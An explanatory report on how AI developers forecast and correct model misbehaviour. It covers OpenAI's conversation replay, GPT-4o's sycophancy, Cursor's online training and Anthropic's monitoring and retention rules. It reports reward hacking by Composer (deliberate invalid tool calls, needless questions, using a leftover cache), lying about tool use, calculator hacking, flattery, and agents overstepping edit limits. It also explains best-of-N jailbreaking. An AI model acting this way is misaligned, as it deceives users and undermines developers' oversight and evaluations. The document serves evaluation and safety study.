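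The difficult prompts did badly partly because of the extremism category, which accounted for three of their six failures. None of the models had given an unsafe answer to any prompt in that category, so the test could not show a change. Without that category, the simulation was right in nine of ten cases and the difficult prompts in seven. Neither method was much use for changes of less than 1.5 times. The simulation was right in eight of those 14 cases and the difficult prompts in nine.

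### Comparison with a simpler forecast

OpenAI could also forecast a new model's faults without simulation by assuming that it will misbehave as often as the previous one. For GPT-5.4, the simulation was more accurate than this simple forecast for 11 of the 20 faults, but it was no better overall.

The researchers used a different score for this comparison. For a forecast rate p, and K faults observed in N replies, the score is −(K log p + (N − K) log(1 − p)). Lower scores are better, and a forecast scores badly if it made the observed number of faults very unlikely. The statistical test gave a p-value of 0.66, which means that if the simulation had no real advantage, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable about two-thirds of the time.

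Common faults have a large effect on this score. The simulation gained about as much from its forecast for lying about tools as it lost from its forecast for made-up facts. Most of its remaining deficit comes from its inaccurate forecast for calculator hacking.

The simple forecast was also hard to beat because GPT-5.4 had many of the same faults as GPT-5.2 at similar rates. The simulation was closer than the simple forecast for eight of the 11 faults whose rates changed by at least a factor of 1.5, and large changes are the ones a developer most needs to be warned about. But before a release, OpenAI knows only which changes the simulation predicts. For eight faults, the simulation predicted a rate for GPT-5.4 that differed from GPT-5.2's observed rate by at least a factor of 1.5, and the rate moved in the predicted direction for only five of them.

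Some of the forecasts for GPT-5.4 were also made after its release. Williams and colleagues publicly registered their first set on 6 March 2026, before the launch. After the launch, they made the simulation more realistic and registered new forecasts on 20 April, one day before anyone on the team looked at the observed rates. The team could not have fitted the new forecasts to the results, but a developer deciding whether to launch GPT-5.4 would have had only the March forecasts. The March forecasts did not clearly beat either the simple forecast (p = 0.64) or estimates based on the difficult prompts (p = 0.13).

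The team later found two mistakes that had made the simulation look better than it was. They had entered GPT-5.2's rate of made-up facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, and had made an error in the estimates based on difficult prompts. After the corrections, the simulation was more accurate than the difficult prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047), but the researchers caution that this isn't confirmation because they made the corrections after seeing the results. They published all three versions so readers can see how much the corrections affect the conclusions.

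### Calculator hacking

Calculator hacking is a form of reward hacking that first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser tool as a calculator but behaves as though it has searched for something. For example, if a user asks what 18% of 4,350 is, the model might enter the calculation in the browser tool and present this as a search. The answer can be correct, but the user may think the model found it in a source.

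OpenAI released GPT-5.1 before it had this method. When the researchers later simulated that release, their audit found the fault, so they believe they could have caught it before launch. This is encouraging because the fault was new, and the old conversations did not need to contain examples of it. The new model produced the examples when it replied.

This is only one fault, and a fairly common one. In an audit of about 700,000 real conversations with GPT-5.4, the researchers found no new kind of misbehaviour. They concluded that, if the audit catches every kind that appears at least ten times, no new kind occurred in more than about 0.003% of cases.

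A simulation that can reveal a fault may still estimate its rate poorly. The simulation would have revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, but its worst forecast was for the same fault in GPT-5.4. It predicted that the fault would nearly disappear, but the rate more than tripled.

### Why the forecasts were wrong

A forecast can fail because the simulation differs from the real product, or because users ask the new model for different things. To measure the first problem, the researchers had GPT-5.4 answer its own users' conversations again. If the simulation were perfect, each fault would be about as common in the new replies as in the original ones. To measure the second, they compared the new replies with GPT-5.4's replies to conversations from GPT-5.2's users.

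Differences between the simulation and the real product caused most of the largest errors. Without them, the worst forecast would have been wrong by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The researchers suspect the main cause was running the model through different software from ChatGPT's, and say they have since fixed this.

The effect of changes in users' behaviour may not stay small. GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 came out about three months apart, and the same people used them for much the same work. The researchers warn that their results don't show how well the method would work after a major change in a model's abilities. If a new model can run a company's accounts for a week, for example, few old conversations will include a request to do that.

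Rates of misbehaviour also vary over time. The rate of a typical type of misbehaviour changed more while a single model was in use than between one model and the next, although OpenAI's changes to the system prompt may explain some of this. The researchers think they should have relied more on recent conversations. A business that tries a model for a week has a similar problem, because that week's work may not be typical.

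### Forecasts for GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6

OpenAI has used the method in its system cards. Before it released GPT-5.6 Sol, it had the model answer conversations from GPT-5.5. OpenAI predicted about the same amount of forbidden content overall, but a rise in forbidden sexual content from 0.05% to 0.07% of replies. It judged this rate low enough for release. It did not run the simulation for Terra or Luna.

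OpenAI compared simulations of the two models so that errors affecting both simulations would partly cancel out. It also had GPT-5.5 answer its own users' conversations again, and the median error was only 1.2. This suggests the simulation had become more realistic, but it doesn't show whether the forecasts for Sol were right.

OpenAI had also published forecasts for GPT-5.5 in April, calling the method experimental and admitting that some estimates had significant biases. By July it had changed the method so much that it could not fairly compare those forecasts with what happened, so the GPT-5.6 system card omits the comparison. OpenAI says it will prioritize such comparisons in future cards. Until it publishes them regularly, the GPT-5.4 study is the main public evidence that the forecasts work.

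### Whether models recognise the replay as a test

OpenAI says that evaluation awareness, where a model recognizes that it is being tested, has already affected the results of some alignment tests. The replayed conversations come from real users, so they should give a model few signs of a test. The researchers checked this with GPT-5.2 in three ways.

OpenAI first gave records of conversations and tests to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether each came from real use or an evaluation. The copy labelled 5.4% of real conversations and 5.1% of replayed ones as evaluations, compared with between 98.9% and 100% of ordinary tests, including two public benchmarks of coding and mathematics. It often relied on obvious clues, such as exam-style questions or a request to save the answer in a file called "solution.py". The real conversations it mistook for evaluations were often from people trying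 out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

This shows that the model could tell the two apart when asked, but not whether it thought about the difference while working. The researchers therefore searched the model's written reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment. They found such statements in 0.018% of real conversations and 0.007% of replayed ones. In a set of artificial tests for scheming, in which a model secretly pursues its own aims, the figure was 26.8%.

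The third check was for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone is overseeing or grading the model. It appeared in 0.12% of real conversations and 0.076% of replayed ones, compared with 62% of the scheming tests and 76% of the reward hacking tests. It appeared in 1.5% of mathematics problems, which give a model little reason to think about oversight.

Replay is much closer to real use than these artificial tests. Part of the gap probably comes from the kind of task, because most ChatGPT conversations don't look like programming exercises. OpenAI also notes that many of its tests use real conversations, which should give a model fewer clues that it is being tested, and the comparison did not include its Challenging Prompts.

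In these checks, GPT-5.2 continued its own conversations with users. A new model normally continues conversations that an older model began, so it might notice that the earlier replies don't sound like its own. The GPT-5.4 study is reassuring on this point because the simulation predicted that the model would mention being tested in 2.7 replies per 100,000, and the observed rate was 2.2.

### Replaying the work of coding agents

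As in a shadow test, an unreleased agent must not act on live systems, so the researchers had a second model imitate its tools. When the agent tries to run a command or open a web page, the second model writes the response the real tool would probably have given.

OpenAI tested this on about 120,000 sessions in which its employees had used Codex with GPT-5.4. The model imitating the tools had access to a record of the original session, a copy of the code from that time, and examples of real tool responses. It could also read some network services but not change them. If the new agent gives the same command as the old one, the imitating model can return the same result, but it has less information to work from when the new agent tries something different.

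A judge then saw the real and simulated versions of a session and chose which was real. Without the extra information, the judge mistook the simulated version for the real one 11.6% of the time. With it, the figure was 49.5%, about the rate expected from guessing. This is a strong result, but GPT-5.4 was both the judge and the imitating model, so it might overlook the kinds of mistakes it makes itself.

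OpenAI used the method to compare GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.4 before giving GPT-5.5 to more of its staff. GPT-5.5 misbehaved slightly more often in several categories, though almost always in minor ways. Sometimes it treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on which code it could change, or took action when the user had only asked a question. Both models had serious faults in 0.01% of cases. A business customer would care about all of these problems, but OpenAI cautioned that the figures mainly describe the risk inside the company, because people outside it use the model differently.

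OpenAI has kept using the method. Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Astra* reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 internal Codex tasks, Astra had about half as many serious flags as GPT-5.6 Sol.

### A public substitute for private conversations

Outside researchers can't see ChatGPT's private conversations, but they could use WildChat, a public collection of one million conversations from 2023 and 2024. WildChat's users got free access to older OpenAI models in return for letting researchers publish what they wrote. OpenAI tried the method on about 100,000 of these conversations.

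Forecasts based on WildChat were wrong by an average factor of 2.44, compared with 1.75 for recent private conversations. The WildChat-based forecasts also picked the better of two models 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Sheahan and Carroll (2026) add in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* that WildChat revealed calculator hacking in GPT-5.1 at about the rate OpenAI saw in real use.

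These results are surprisingly good for conversations that are two or three years old. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting. Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error for the misalignment categories only from 3.6 to 4.0.

WildChat was much less useful for the six faults that Sheahan and Carroll connect with agents, which include lying about tools and falsely claiming to have finished work. The errors for these faults were about 37 times larger than for the others. A business that wants to give an agent long tasks would therefore learn little from WildChat about the faults it most needs to avoid.

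Sheahan and Carroll also used 10,000 of the prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. An OpenAI model judged every reply, so it may have favoured other OpenAI models. Eleven of the models also appeared in a comparison made with Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented situations, and the two comparisons ranked them in almost the same order. Sheahan and Carroll don't know whether both methods measured serious risks or mainly picked up ordinary faults, such as following instructions poorly.

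### Why the results may not apply to business customers

The main study left out conversations from ChatGPT Enterprise, the API and Codex, the services businesses are most likely to use. It also left out Temporary Chats and any conversation with an attached file. It included only users who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models, which business contracts often forbid. The law firm with 300 supply contracts would be left out even if it had given permission, because its work depends on attached files.

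Business customers also use models differently from people in ordinary chat. They may give the model lengthy standing instructions, connect it to private databases and run it without a person reading each reply. A fault that is rare in ChatGPT could be common in a business customer's product, or the reverse. The Codex experiment comes closest to business use, but its users were OpenAI employees working on OpenAI's code.

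OpenAI also does not expect replay to measure faults that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. That would exclude faults as rare as the cover-ups by early versions of Mythos Preview in Claude Code. OpenAI therefore treats replay as an addition to red-teaming and other targeted tests.

A business could do its own replay during early access by giving the new model last month's requests and comparing the answers with the old model's. It would not have to send its records to the developer for study. The law firm did something similar when it tried the model on contracts its lawyers had already reviewed. If several customers reported only the number of faults they found, the developer could learn something about business use without reading anyone's contracts, though the customers would have to count the same kinds of faults.

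### What customers and replay can each reveal

Customers can find out what happens after the model replies, which a replay that ends with the reply would miss. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes a user who asked ChatGPT for an Excel macro to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, but the model did not ask what the user meant. It wrote code that deleted entire rows without making a backup, and the user ran it and lost all their data. A grader might have noticed the danger in the code, but Sheahan says the fault would have been hard to detect without the user's reaction.

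People also give a new model tasks that they would not have given the old one. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model the company trained for long tasks. During limited use by staff, the model failed in ways that OpenAI's existing tests had missed, and the company paused access. It built new tests from these failures and added monitoring of whole sessions before restoring limited access. Customers with different work might find other failures that the tests miss.

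The customer also knows what a good result looks like. A lawyer can tell when a summary leaves out the clause that matters to her client, which a general grader may miss if the answer is clear and polite. She can also judge whether a mistake is trivial or could ruin the deal.

Replay is better at finding faults that users don't notice. GPT-5.4 lied about tools in roughly one reply in 480. At the same rate, the law firm's 3,000 replies would include about six such lies. The lawyers might miss every one, because a false claim to have checked a document looks the same as a true one. OpenAI's grader can compare the claim with the model's reasoning and its record of tool use.

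Replay also compares models fairly, since they can answer the same messages. OpenAI can repeat it for each new snapshot without waiting for customers, and nobody acts on a bad answer. A law firm that tries one snapshot for a week would have to repeat the trial to find out whether the next one was better.

The two methods could work well together. Suppose a lawyer reports on Thursday that the model claimed to have read an appendix that was missing. The developer could write a grader for that fault and count how often it occurs in 200,000 old conversations. It could then change the model and repeat the count before Tuesday's launch. This would work only if the old conversations included requests similar to the lawyer's, but OpenAI's study left out every conversation with an attached file.

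## How feedback from use changed GPT-4o and Cursor's models

If the developer confirms the lawyer's complaint that its model claims to have read a missing appendix, the developer still has to make the model stop. It can rewrite the system prompt, add a safeguard, withdraw the version, write a test for later versions, train the model on new examples, or change the reward signals. These responses take anywhere from hours to months and need very different amounts of customer data.

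### From a report to a change in the model

Rewriting the system prompt is usually the quickest fix. An engineer can add a line telling the model to list every document it could not open, and the change takes effect with the next request. She needs the lawyer's description of the fault but not the contract itself. However, an instruction that helps with contracts may make the model too particular on other tasks.

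A safeguard can be nearly as quick if the rule is simple. For example, a short program could compare the documents the model cites with a record of the files it opened, and hold back any answer that cites an unopened file. The program wouldn't need the files' contents. A classifier that judges the text itself takes longer to build, because engineers have to collect good and bad answers and check how often it blocks the good ones.

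The developer can withdraw a version without understanding the fault, as long as it knows the old version was better overall and can still run it. But everyone loses the new version's improvements, and customers who have adjusted their software to the new version must adjust it again.

A regression test checks whether an old fault has come back. The developer needs at least one request that triggers the fault and a way to tell a good answer from a bad one. It can often invent these, for instance by writing a contract that mentions an Appendix C and leaving the appendix out. The test doesn't fix the model already in use, so it helps only if the developer runs it on later versions and is willing to delay a launch when a version fails.

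New training examples can fix a fault more thoroughly, but the engineers may need hundreds of them. With only a few, the model might become more careful only about appendices. The engineers would also have to test the model again after retraining it. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT in about a year, so a fault found just too late for one update might have remained for more than two months until the next.

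A developer can also turn users' reactions into a reward signal. Nobody has to write a report, and the developer can repeat the training every few hours. But the developer needs a large, steady supply of reactions and permission to train on them. If it misreads the reactions, it can make the model worse for everyone.

Developers rarely say how a particular piece of feedback changed a model. Anthropic, for example, credits early testers with shaping Opus 4.6 but doesn't name any change they caused. OpenAI and Cursor, the code editor company, have published more about how they trained models on users' reactions.

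### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had offered its GPT-4o model in ChatGPT since May 2024. On 24 April 2025, the company began rolling out an update meant to make the model's personality more intuitive and effective. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, confirmed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI acknowledged that this could be a safety problem for people who were mentally unwell or emotionally reliant on the model.

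The update combined several changes, including better use of feedback, memory and more recent data. Each had looked beneficial by itself. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. The signal is often useful because a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong, but people also tend to approve of replies that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It called this an early assessment and published no figures, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs signal contributed.

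An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a man asks ChatGPT whether he should leave his job to sell candles online. A candid reply tells him that he would need forty orders a day to pay his rent. It scores 0.80 for quality and 0.55 for users' approval. A flattering reply calls the plan brave and scores 0.70 for quality and 0.90 for approval. The developer combines the scores using a weight w between 0 and 1:

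reward = (1 − w) × quality + w × approval

The candid reply earns 0.80 − 0.25w and the flattering one earns 0.70 + 0.20w. The two rewards are equal when w is 0.10 ÷ 0.45, or about 0.22. Above that weight, the flattering reply earns more, so training makes flattering replies more common.

This also shows why testing each change separately may not be enough. Suppose w starts at 0.10 and two planned changes would each raise it by 0.08. Either change alone raises w to 0.18, and the candid reply still scores higher, at 0.755 to 0.736. Both together raise w to 0.26, and the flattering reply then scores higher, at 0.752 to 0.735. OpenAI's real training used more signals, but its account of changes that were harmless separately and harmful together fits this pattern.

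In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first account of the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. In the example, the developer might ask for the man's opinion again after a month. If he has left his job and run out of money, approval of the flattering reply might have fallen to 0.50 and approval of the candid one risen to 0.70. The candid reply would then score higher at any weight. The correction is sensible, but the developer has to wait a month for each score and work out which of many conversations affected the man's opinion.

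### Why OpenAI launched the update

OpenAI's fixed tests of the model's behaviour generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update in A/B tests seemed to like it. The A/B tests were a poor check for this fault because they counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that OpenAI had just added to the training. In the candle example, approval in such a test would rise from 0.55 to 0.90, and the flattering model would pass.

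Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its changed tone and style. Their hands-on testing did not explicitly cover sycophancy, although OpenAI staff had discussed the risk for some time. The company's Model Spec, its published guide to how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy, and its researchers were studying related problems such as emotional reliance. But OpenAI's launch process included no test for sycophancy, so the testers had no score to support their concerns.

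OpenAI had to choose between the testers' impressions and the favourable results. It launched the update because users had liked it, and later called this "the wrong call". OpenAI could have investigated the testers' unease quickly. For example, the testers could have written fifty requests for personal advice, given them to the old and new versions, and compared the replies. The decision to launch is understandable, since a company that delayed every launch because someone felt uneasy would release very little, but a few days' delay would have done little harm here because the existing model already worked well.

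OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April and watched early use and feedback over the next two days. By Sunday the company could see that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt late that night, which it said reduced much of the harm, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. The rollback took about 24 hours because OpenAI wanted to keep the service stable and avoid causing new problems. The episode lasted about five days, but 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, so many of them could have received bad advice.

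### What OpenAI changed about its launches

After the rollback, OpenAI began adding tests for sycophancy to its launch process. It also promised to treat problems with personality and reliability as reasons to block a launch, even if the only evidence was testers' impressions and the A/B tests looked good. This rule directly addresses the mistake, but it still depends on managers being willing to overrule good A/B results, and OpenAI did not say how strong the testers' doubts must be.

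OpenAI planned to add an "alpha" phase before some launches, in which volunteers would try the model and give direct feedback. This resembles customer testing because volunteers can explain what went wrong. But volunteers are probably more enthusiastic and experienced than most users, so they may miss faults that affect beginners.

The company also promised to announce even small changes to ChatGPT and describe their known limitations. It had not announced the April update in advance because it expected the effects to be subtle. Announcements would particularly help businesses, which could rerun their own tests instead of wondering why their results had changed.

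OpenAI's two accounts don't separate consumers from business users. The people who pressed the feedback buttons were probably mostly consumers, and the company said that many people had begun using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which had been less common a year earlier. A business whose staff used the same version of ChatGPT would therefore have been using a model whose personality was shaped largely by other people's tastes. A flattering model can harm a business too. If the law firm's client asked whether it was paying too much for the manufacturer, a reply that praised its judgement could cost it a lot of money.

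### How Cursor trained Tab on accepted suggestions

Cursor's Tab feature predicts what a programmer will do next and may suggest an edit, which the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) explains how Cursor trained the model on whether programmers accepted its suggestions. The method is online reinforcement learning (RL), which here means training the model with rewards that come from live use. Tab was handling more than 400 million requests a day, so Cursor had plenty of data.

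In a simplified version of the method, the model gets a reward of 0.75 for a suggestion the programmer accepts, −0.25 for one the programmer rejects, and 0 for suggesting nothing. If the chance of acceptance is p, the average reward for a suggestion is 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, so suggesting has a higher average reward than suggesting nothing only when p is above 25%. Cursor's actual reward also depends on the size of the edit and possible further suggestions elsewhere in the code.

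Cursor uses a policy gradient method, which estimates how to adjust the model to raise its average reward J:

∇J = E[∇ log π(a | s) × R(s, a)]

Here s is the current state of the code, a is the model's action, π(a | s) is the probability that the model takes that action in that state, and R is the reward. E means the average over many cases, and ∇ gives the direction in which to adjust the model. In effect, the model becomes more likely to make suggestions like those users accepted in similar code, and less likely to make suggestions like those they rejected.

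This formula works only if the suggestions came from the version of the model that Cursor is adjusting. After each update, Cursor therefore has to release the new version to users and collect their reactions before updating it again. In 2025, this took 1.5 to 2 hours.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and programmers accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Suppose the old model made 1,000 suggestions and programmers accepted 300. If the 28% is a relative increase, the new model would make 790 suggestions in the same situations and programmers would accept about 303. They would accept almost as many suggestions as before but reject about 30% fewer. This is useful because bad suggestions are distracting, but Jain does not report whether the accepted code was correct.

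### Training Composer every few hours

Composer, Cursor's coding agent, can read files, edit them and run commands. Most of its training takes place in simulated coding sessions. A programmer's computer is easier to simulate than the programmer, who may give vague instructions, change her mind or delete the model's work. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues (March 2026), describes how Cursor added training on live use because programmers' behavior is hard to simulate.

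Cursor collects billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version of the model and turns their responses into rewards. It then adjusts the model, tests the new version for serious regressions, and releases it to users if the results are good. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release several versions in a day.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with A/B tests. The model's edits remained in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and the delay before a response fell by 10.3%. If these are relative changes, 1,000 dissatisfied messages would have become about 969. These gains are small, and Jackson and colleagues don't say how many users took part, how uncertain the figures are, or whether the gains came from one training cycle or many.

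Whether an edit survives is probably a better signal than a thumbs-up, because the programmer has had a chance to run the code and change it. But she may keep code with a security flaw she hasn't noticed. At the time of the post, most feedback arrived within an hour of an edit, and many flaws take much longer to cause trouble.

The short cycle also leaves little time for safety testing. A single update is unlikely to change the model much, so a quick automated test may be reasonable each time. However, a fault could grow over fifty updates without any one of them looking worse than the last. Comparing each version with a fixed older one, as well as with its predecessor, would make the fault easier to catch.

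### The rewards that Composer exploited

Jackson and colleagues describe two cases of reward hacking. In the first, Cursor discarded any example in which Composer made an invalid tool call, such as a badly written request to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, to avoid a negative reward. If success earns 1, failure earns −1 and the model has a 20% chance of success, an honest attempt earns −0.6 on average, while an invalid call earns 0. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as bad examples.

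In the second case, Composer learned to ask a clarifying question instead of making a risky edit, since it could not lose reward for code it hadn't written. Some questions are helpful, because an agent can do a lot of damage by guessing. But the reward did not limit how often the model asked. Cursor noticed the problem through monitoring and changed the reward. Without that change, the share of responses with edits would have fallen steeply.

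Tab also gets no penalty when it suggests nothing, but this works well because the programmer can just keep typing. Someone who has asked an agent to repair a program needs it to do the work. Developers therefore can't assume a reward that suits one product will suit another, even when the same people use both.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk in live training but also harder for a model to get away with. In a simulation, a model that cheats gets a higher score. Real users want to finish their work and will object, so each attempt shows the developer what is wrong with the reward. This argument is convincing for faults that annoy users, such as endless questions, but weak for faults that users like. GPT-4o's users gave favourable feedback when it flattered them, and a programmer may be happy with code that runs perfectly but leaks passwords.

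Simulated training causes reward hacking too. Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* describes an artificial task in which the company deleted a feature from a program and asked the model to rebuild it. The model found a leftover cache file and used it to recover part of the deleted code. Cursor caught this kind of shortcut with automated monitoring tools. Developers need such monitoring whether the reward comes from a simulation or from real users.

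### Turning faults into tests and training

Besides training on customers' sessions, Cursor tests its models on tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes these tests, called CursorBench. A typical task requires changing 181 lines of code, compared with 7 to 10 in two widely used public tests, and has a much shorter description. These sessions let Cursor test the model on realistic work without asking customers for private code, but its engineers may work differently from those at a bank or hospital.

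Cursor also has smaller tests for particular faults. One checks whether the model leaves code alone when a user has only asked a question, and another checks how it handles an interruption. Cursor sometimes adds a reward during training to correct a new fault. For example, the model left long reasoning in code comments and at times stopped using any tool except the terminal.

If an agent makes hundreds of tool calls in a session and one of them is to a tool that doesn't exist, the mistake barely affects a single reward given at the end, so that reward is a poor way to correct it. For Composer 2.5, Cursor therefore inserted a short written hint at the point of the mistake, such as a reminder of the available tools. The hint made the right choice more likely, and Cursor then trained the model to make similar choices at that point without the hint.

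This method could make use of written complaints, although Cursor does not say that its hints came from customers. In the lawyer's case, the developer could recreate the fault with an invented contract and add the hint "Appendix C is not in the folder" just before the model claims to have read the appendix. The lawyer's one-sentence explanation would then help train the model, and her client's documents would stay private.

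### Whose data developers can train on

Cursor lets customers decide whether it can train on their data. According to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, the company does not train on customer data when Privacy Mode is on. When it is off, Cursor may store and train on code, prompts and actions in the editor. Cursor's *Privacy and data* explains that Privacy Mode is on by default for enterprise teams and that administrators can stop members from turning it off.

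Cursor doesn't say in its posts about Tab and Composer whose sessions it used, but under these rules they should have come only from people with Privacy Mode off. Many of these people were probably individual programmers or members of small teams. Large companies often have older code, stricter rules and more people who must approve a change, so a model trained on other people's reactions may improve less for these companies. Jackson and colleagues are exploring versions of Composer for particular organisations. An organisation that wanted one would presumably have to let Cursor train on its data.

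Customers also have to trust the company to follow its rules. SpaceX completed its purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026, as Cursor (2026) announced. Cursor had already begun training a larger model with SpaceXAI, SpaceX's AI business, using what it called their "combined data". ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' policies, found the same promise about Privacy Mode in a copy of Cursor's rules from 9 September. But The Information's *Cursor Staff Investigated Whether Confidential Data Reached SpaceX for AI Training* reports an investigation by Cursor's staff. The investigation suggests that a privacy setting alone may not reassure a cautious customer, though it does not prove that any data reached SpaceX.

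Anthropic also treats consumers and businesses differently. Under its *Data policies*, updated in 2025, the company trains new models on data from Free, Pro and Max accounts if the user has the relevant setting on. A separate policy still rules out such training for Team and Enterprise plans and the API. Since March 2023, OpenAI has likewise not trained on API customers' data unless they agree.

A rule against training on customer data does not always stop a developer from storing it. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) reports that Anthropic began keeping data from Fable 5 for 30 days for safety work, even though several enterprise customers had zero data retention agreements.

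### Why businesses send written reports

These rules probably make written reports more important for business customers than for consumers. When a consumer presses a feedback button, the developer can train on the whole conversation if her settings allow it. The law firm normally can't share a session that contains its client's contracts, so if it wants the developer to fix a fault, someone has to describe the fault without revealing anything confidential.

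The lawyer can explain why the false claim is serious, but she may leave out the exact request, the model version she used, or what the model did before the mistake. The developer then may not be able to reproduce the mistake.

A developer can rewrite a system prompt or create a regression test from a few good reports, but a reward like Cursor's needs a huge number of user reactions. Consumers and individual programmers may therefore influence a model continuously through training, while a large company has to persuade someone at the developer to act on its complaint.

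The law firm could make its report much more useful by writing a short, fictional contract that triggers the same false claim. It could attach the exact request, the model's answer, the answer it wanted and the number of times the fault appeared in, say, twenty attempts. The developer could then test every new snapshot with the contract without asking the firm's client for permission.

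## Monitoring of business customers after the release of Claude Fable 5

A fictional contract helps only if a lawyer has noticed the fault and someone at the firm has time to write it up. Without such reports, a developer may know little about how businesses use its model after release. Its staff can't freely read customers' conversations even when it stores them, and under zero data retention there are no stored conversations to review. Many businesses also get the model through another company. A bank might use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock or legal software from Harvey, and its employees may complain to Amazon or Harvey instead of Anthropic.

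### Worse answers in August 2025

In early August 2025, users began to complain that Claude's answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the company could not at first tell these complaints from normal variation in feedback. By late August the complaints were so frequent and persistent that Anthropic investigated and found three bugs in the systems that run its models. It had introduced the bugs while changing those systems, so customers who tried the models before launch could not have found them.

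One bug sent requests for the Sonnet 4 model to the wrong servers, where the model gave worse answers. From 5 August this happened to about 0.8% of requests. A company that sent 1,000 requests a day would have had about eight misrouted each day, probably too few for anyone to see a pattern. On 29 August Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread traffic among its servers, and the problem grew. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misrouted. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server as the first, so some people got bad answers repeatedly while others saw nothing wrong.

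Another bug put Thai or Chinese characters into some English answers and obvious errors into code. The last bug sometimes made the model ignore the most likely next word, and the same prompt could work once and fail the next time. Users' complaints helped Anthropic trace it. After engineers undid the faulty change for the Haiku 3.5 model, they noticed complaints about Opus 3 that matched the same bug, and they undid the change there too.

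Anthropic normally checks such changes with benchmarks, safety tests, spot checks by engineers and canary releases. Its evaluations missed the decline that users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. For example, a model that writes a broken line of code and then repairs it gets full marks on a test that scores only the finished program, but the programmer who watched may still feel that the model has got worse.

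Privacy rules also slowed the diagnosis. Anthropic limits when its engineers can look at users' conversations, especially those not submitted as feedback, so the engineers often lacked the examples needed to reproduce a bug. Anthropic does not estimate how long this delayed them. It also blames itself for relying too much on noisy evaluations and for failing to connect a jump in complaints on 29 August with the change it had made that day.

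The complaints were confusing because the bugs affected some ways of accessing the model much more than others. On Bedrock, the share of Sonnet 4 requests sent to the wrong servers peaked at 0.18%, while on Google's cloud service it stayed below 0.0004%. A business using Claude through Google would have had almost no reason to complain in the same week that many direct customers did.

Anthropic promised to run quality tests continuously on its live systems and to build tools for investigating complaints without weakening privacy. It also asked users to keep reporting problems.

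### The 30-day rule for Fable 5

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, along with Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards for approved organisations. Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, a new condition of using either model is that the company or its cloud partner keeps every prompt and answer for 30 days, even if the customer has a zero data retention agreement. The next day, the advisory firm Forrester warned clients in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security* (2026) that customers could not opt out.

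A company could keep zero retention for all its work only by using an older model. It could also turn on retention in one workspace for Fable 5 and leave it off in others. The law firm might then use Fable 5 for its marketing and an older model for clients' contracts, but it would not be using the better model for its most valuable work.

By default, no Anthropic staff could read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could open one if, for example, an automated system had flagged it, and Anthropic recorded each access in a log that the reviewers could not alter. Anthropic would delete the data after 30 days unless a system had flagged it or the law required the company to keep it.

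Anthropic argued for the rule on the grounds that some attacks are visible only across many requests. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. If each version has an independent 1% chance of getting past the safeguards, the chance that at least one of 300 succeeds is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. A system that checks each request and then discards it may miss the successful one, but it could detect the 300 near-copies if it stored them.

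A thief who uses a company's stolen password or access key may send requests that each look ordinary, as Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* (2026) points out. Only a change in behaviour over days or weeks might reveal the theft. Anthropic later described an operation against roughly 50 organisations in which one AI agent assigned attack tasks to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions.

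These are good reasons to look at requests together, but they don't show how much a developer must store. A developer could catch many best-of-N attacks by counting how often its classifiers block each account, without keeping any text. Counting would not work against an attacker whose requests all look harmless and are dangerous only in combination. Help Net Security notes that Anthropic has not argued that detection needs exactly 30 days. An attacker could wait five weeks between steps, which is longer than that period.

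### Objections from regulated firms

Anthropic had expected customers to dislike the rule. In *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*, Metz quotes the company as acknowledging that the rule would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not do the same.

Many regulated firms accepted the security argument but still found the model difficult to use. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that when a firm lets a new company store its data, the firm must tell its own customers, update its contracts, and meet internal rules on storing and auditing sensitive material. This can take a lot of work even if everyone involved trusts Anthropic.

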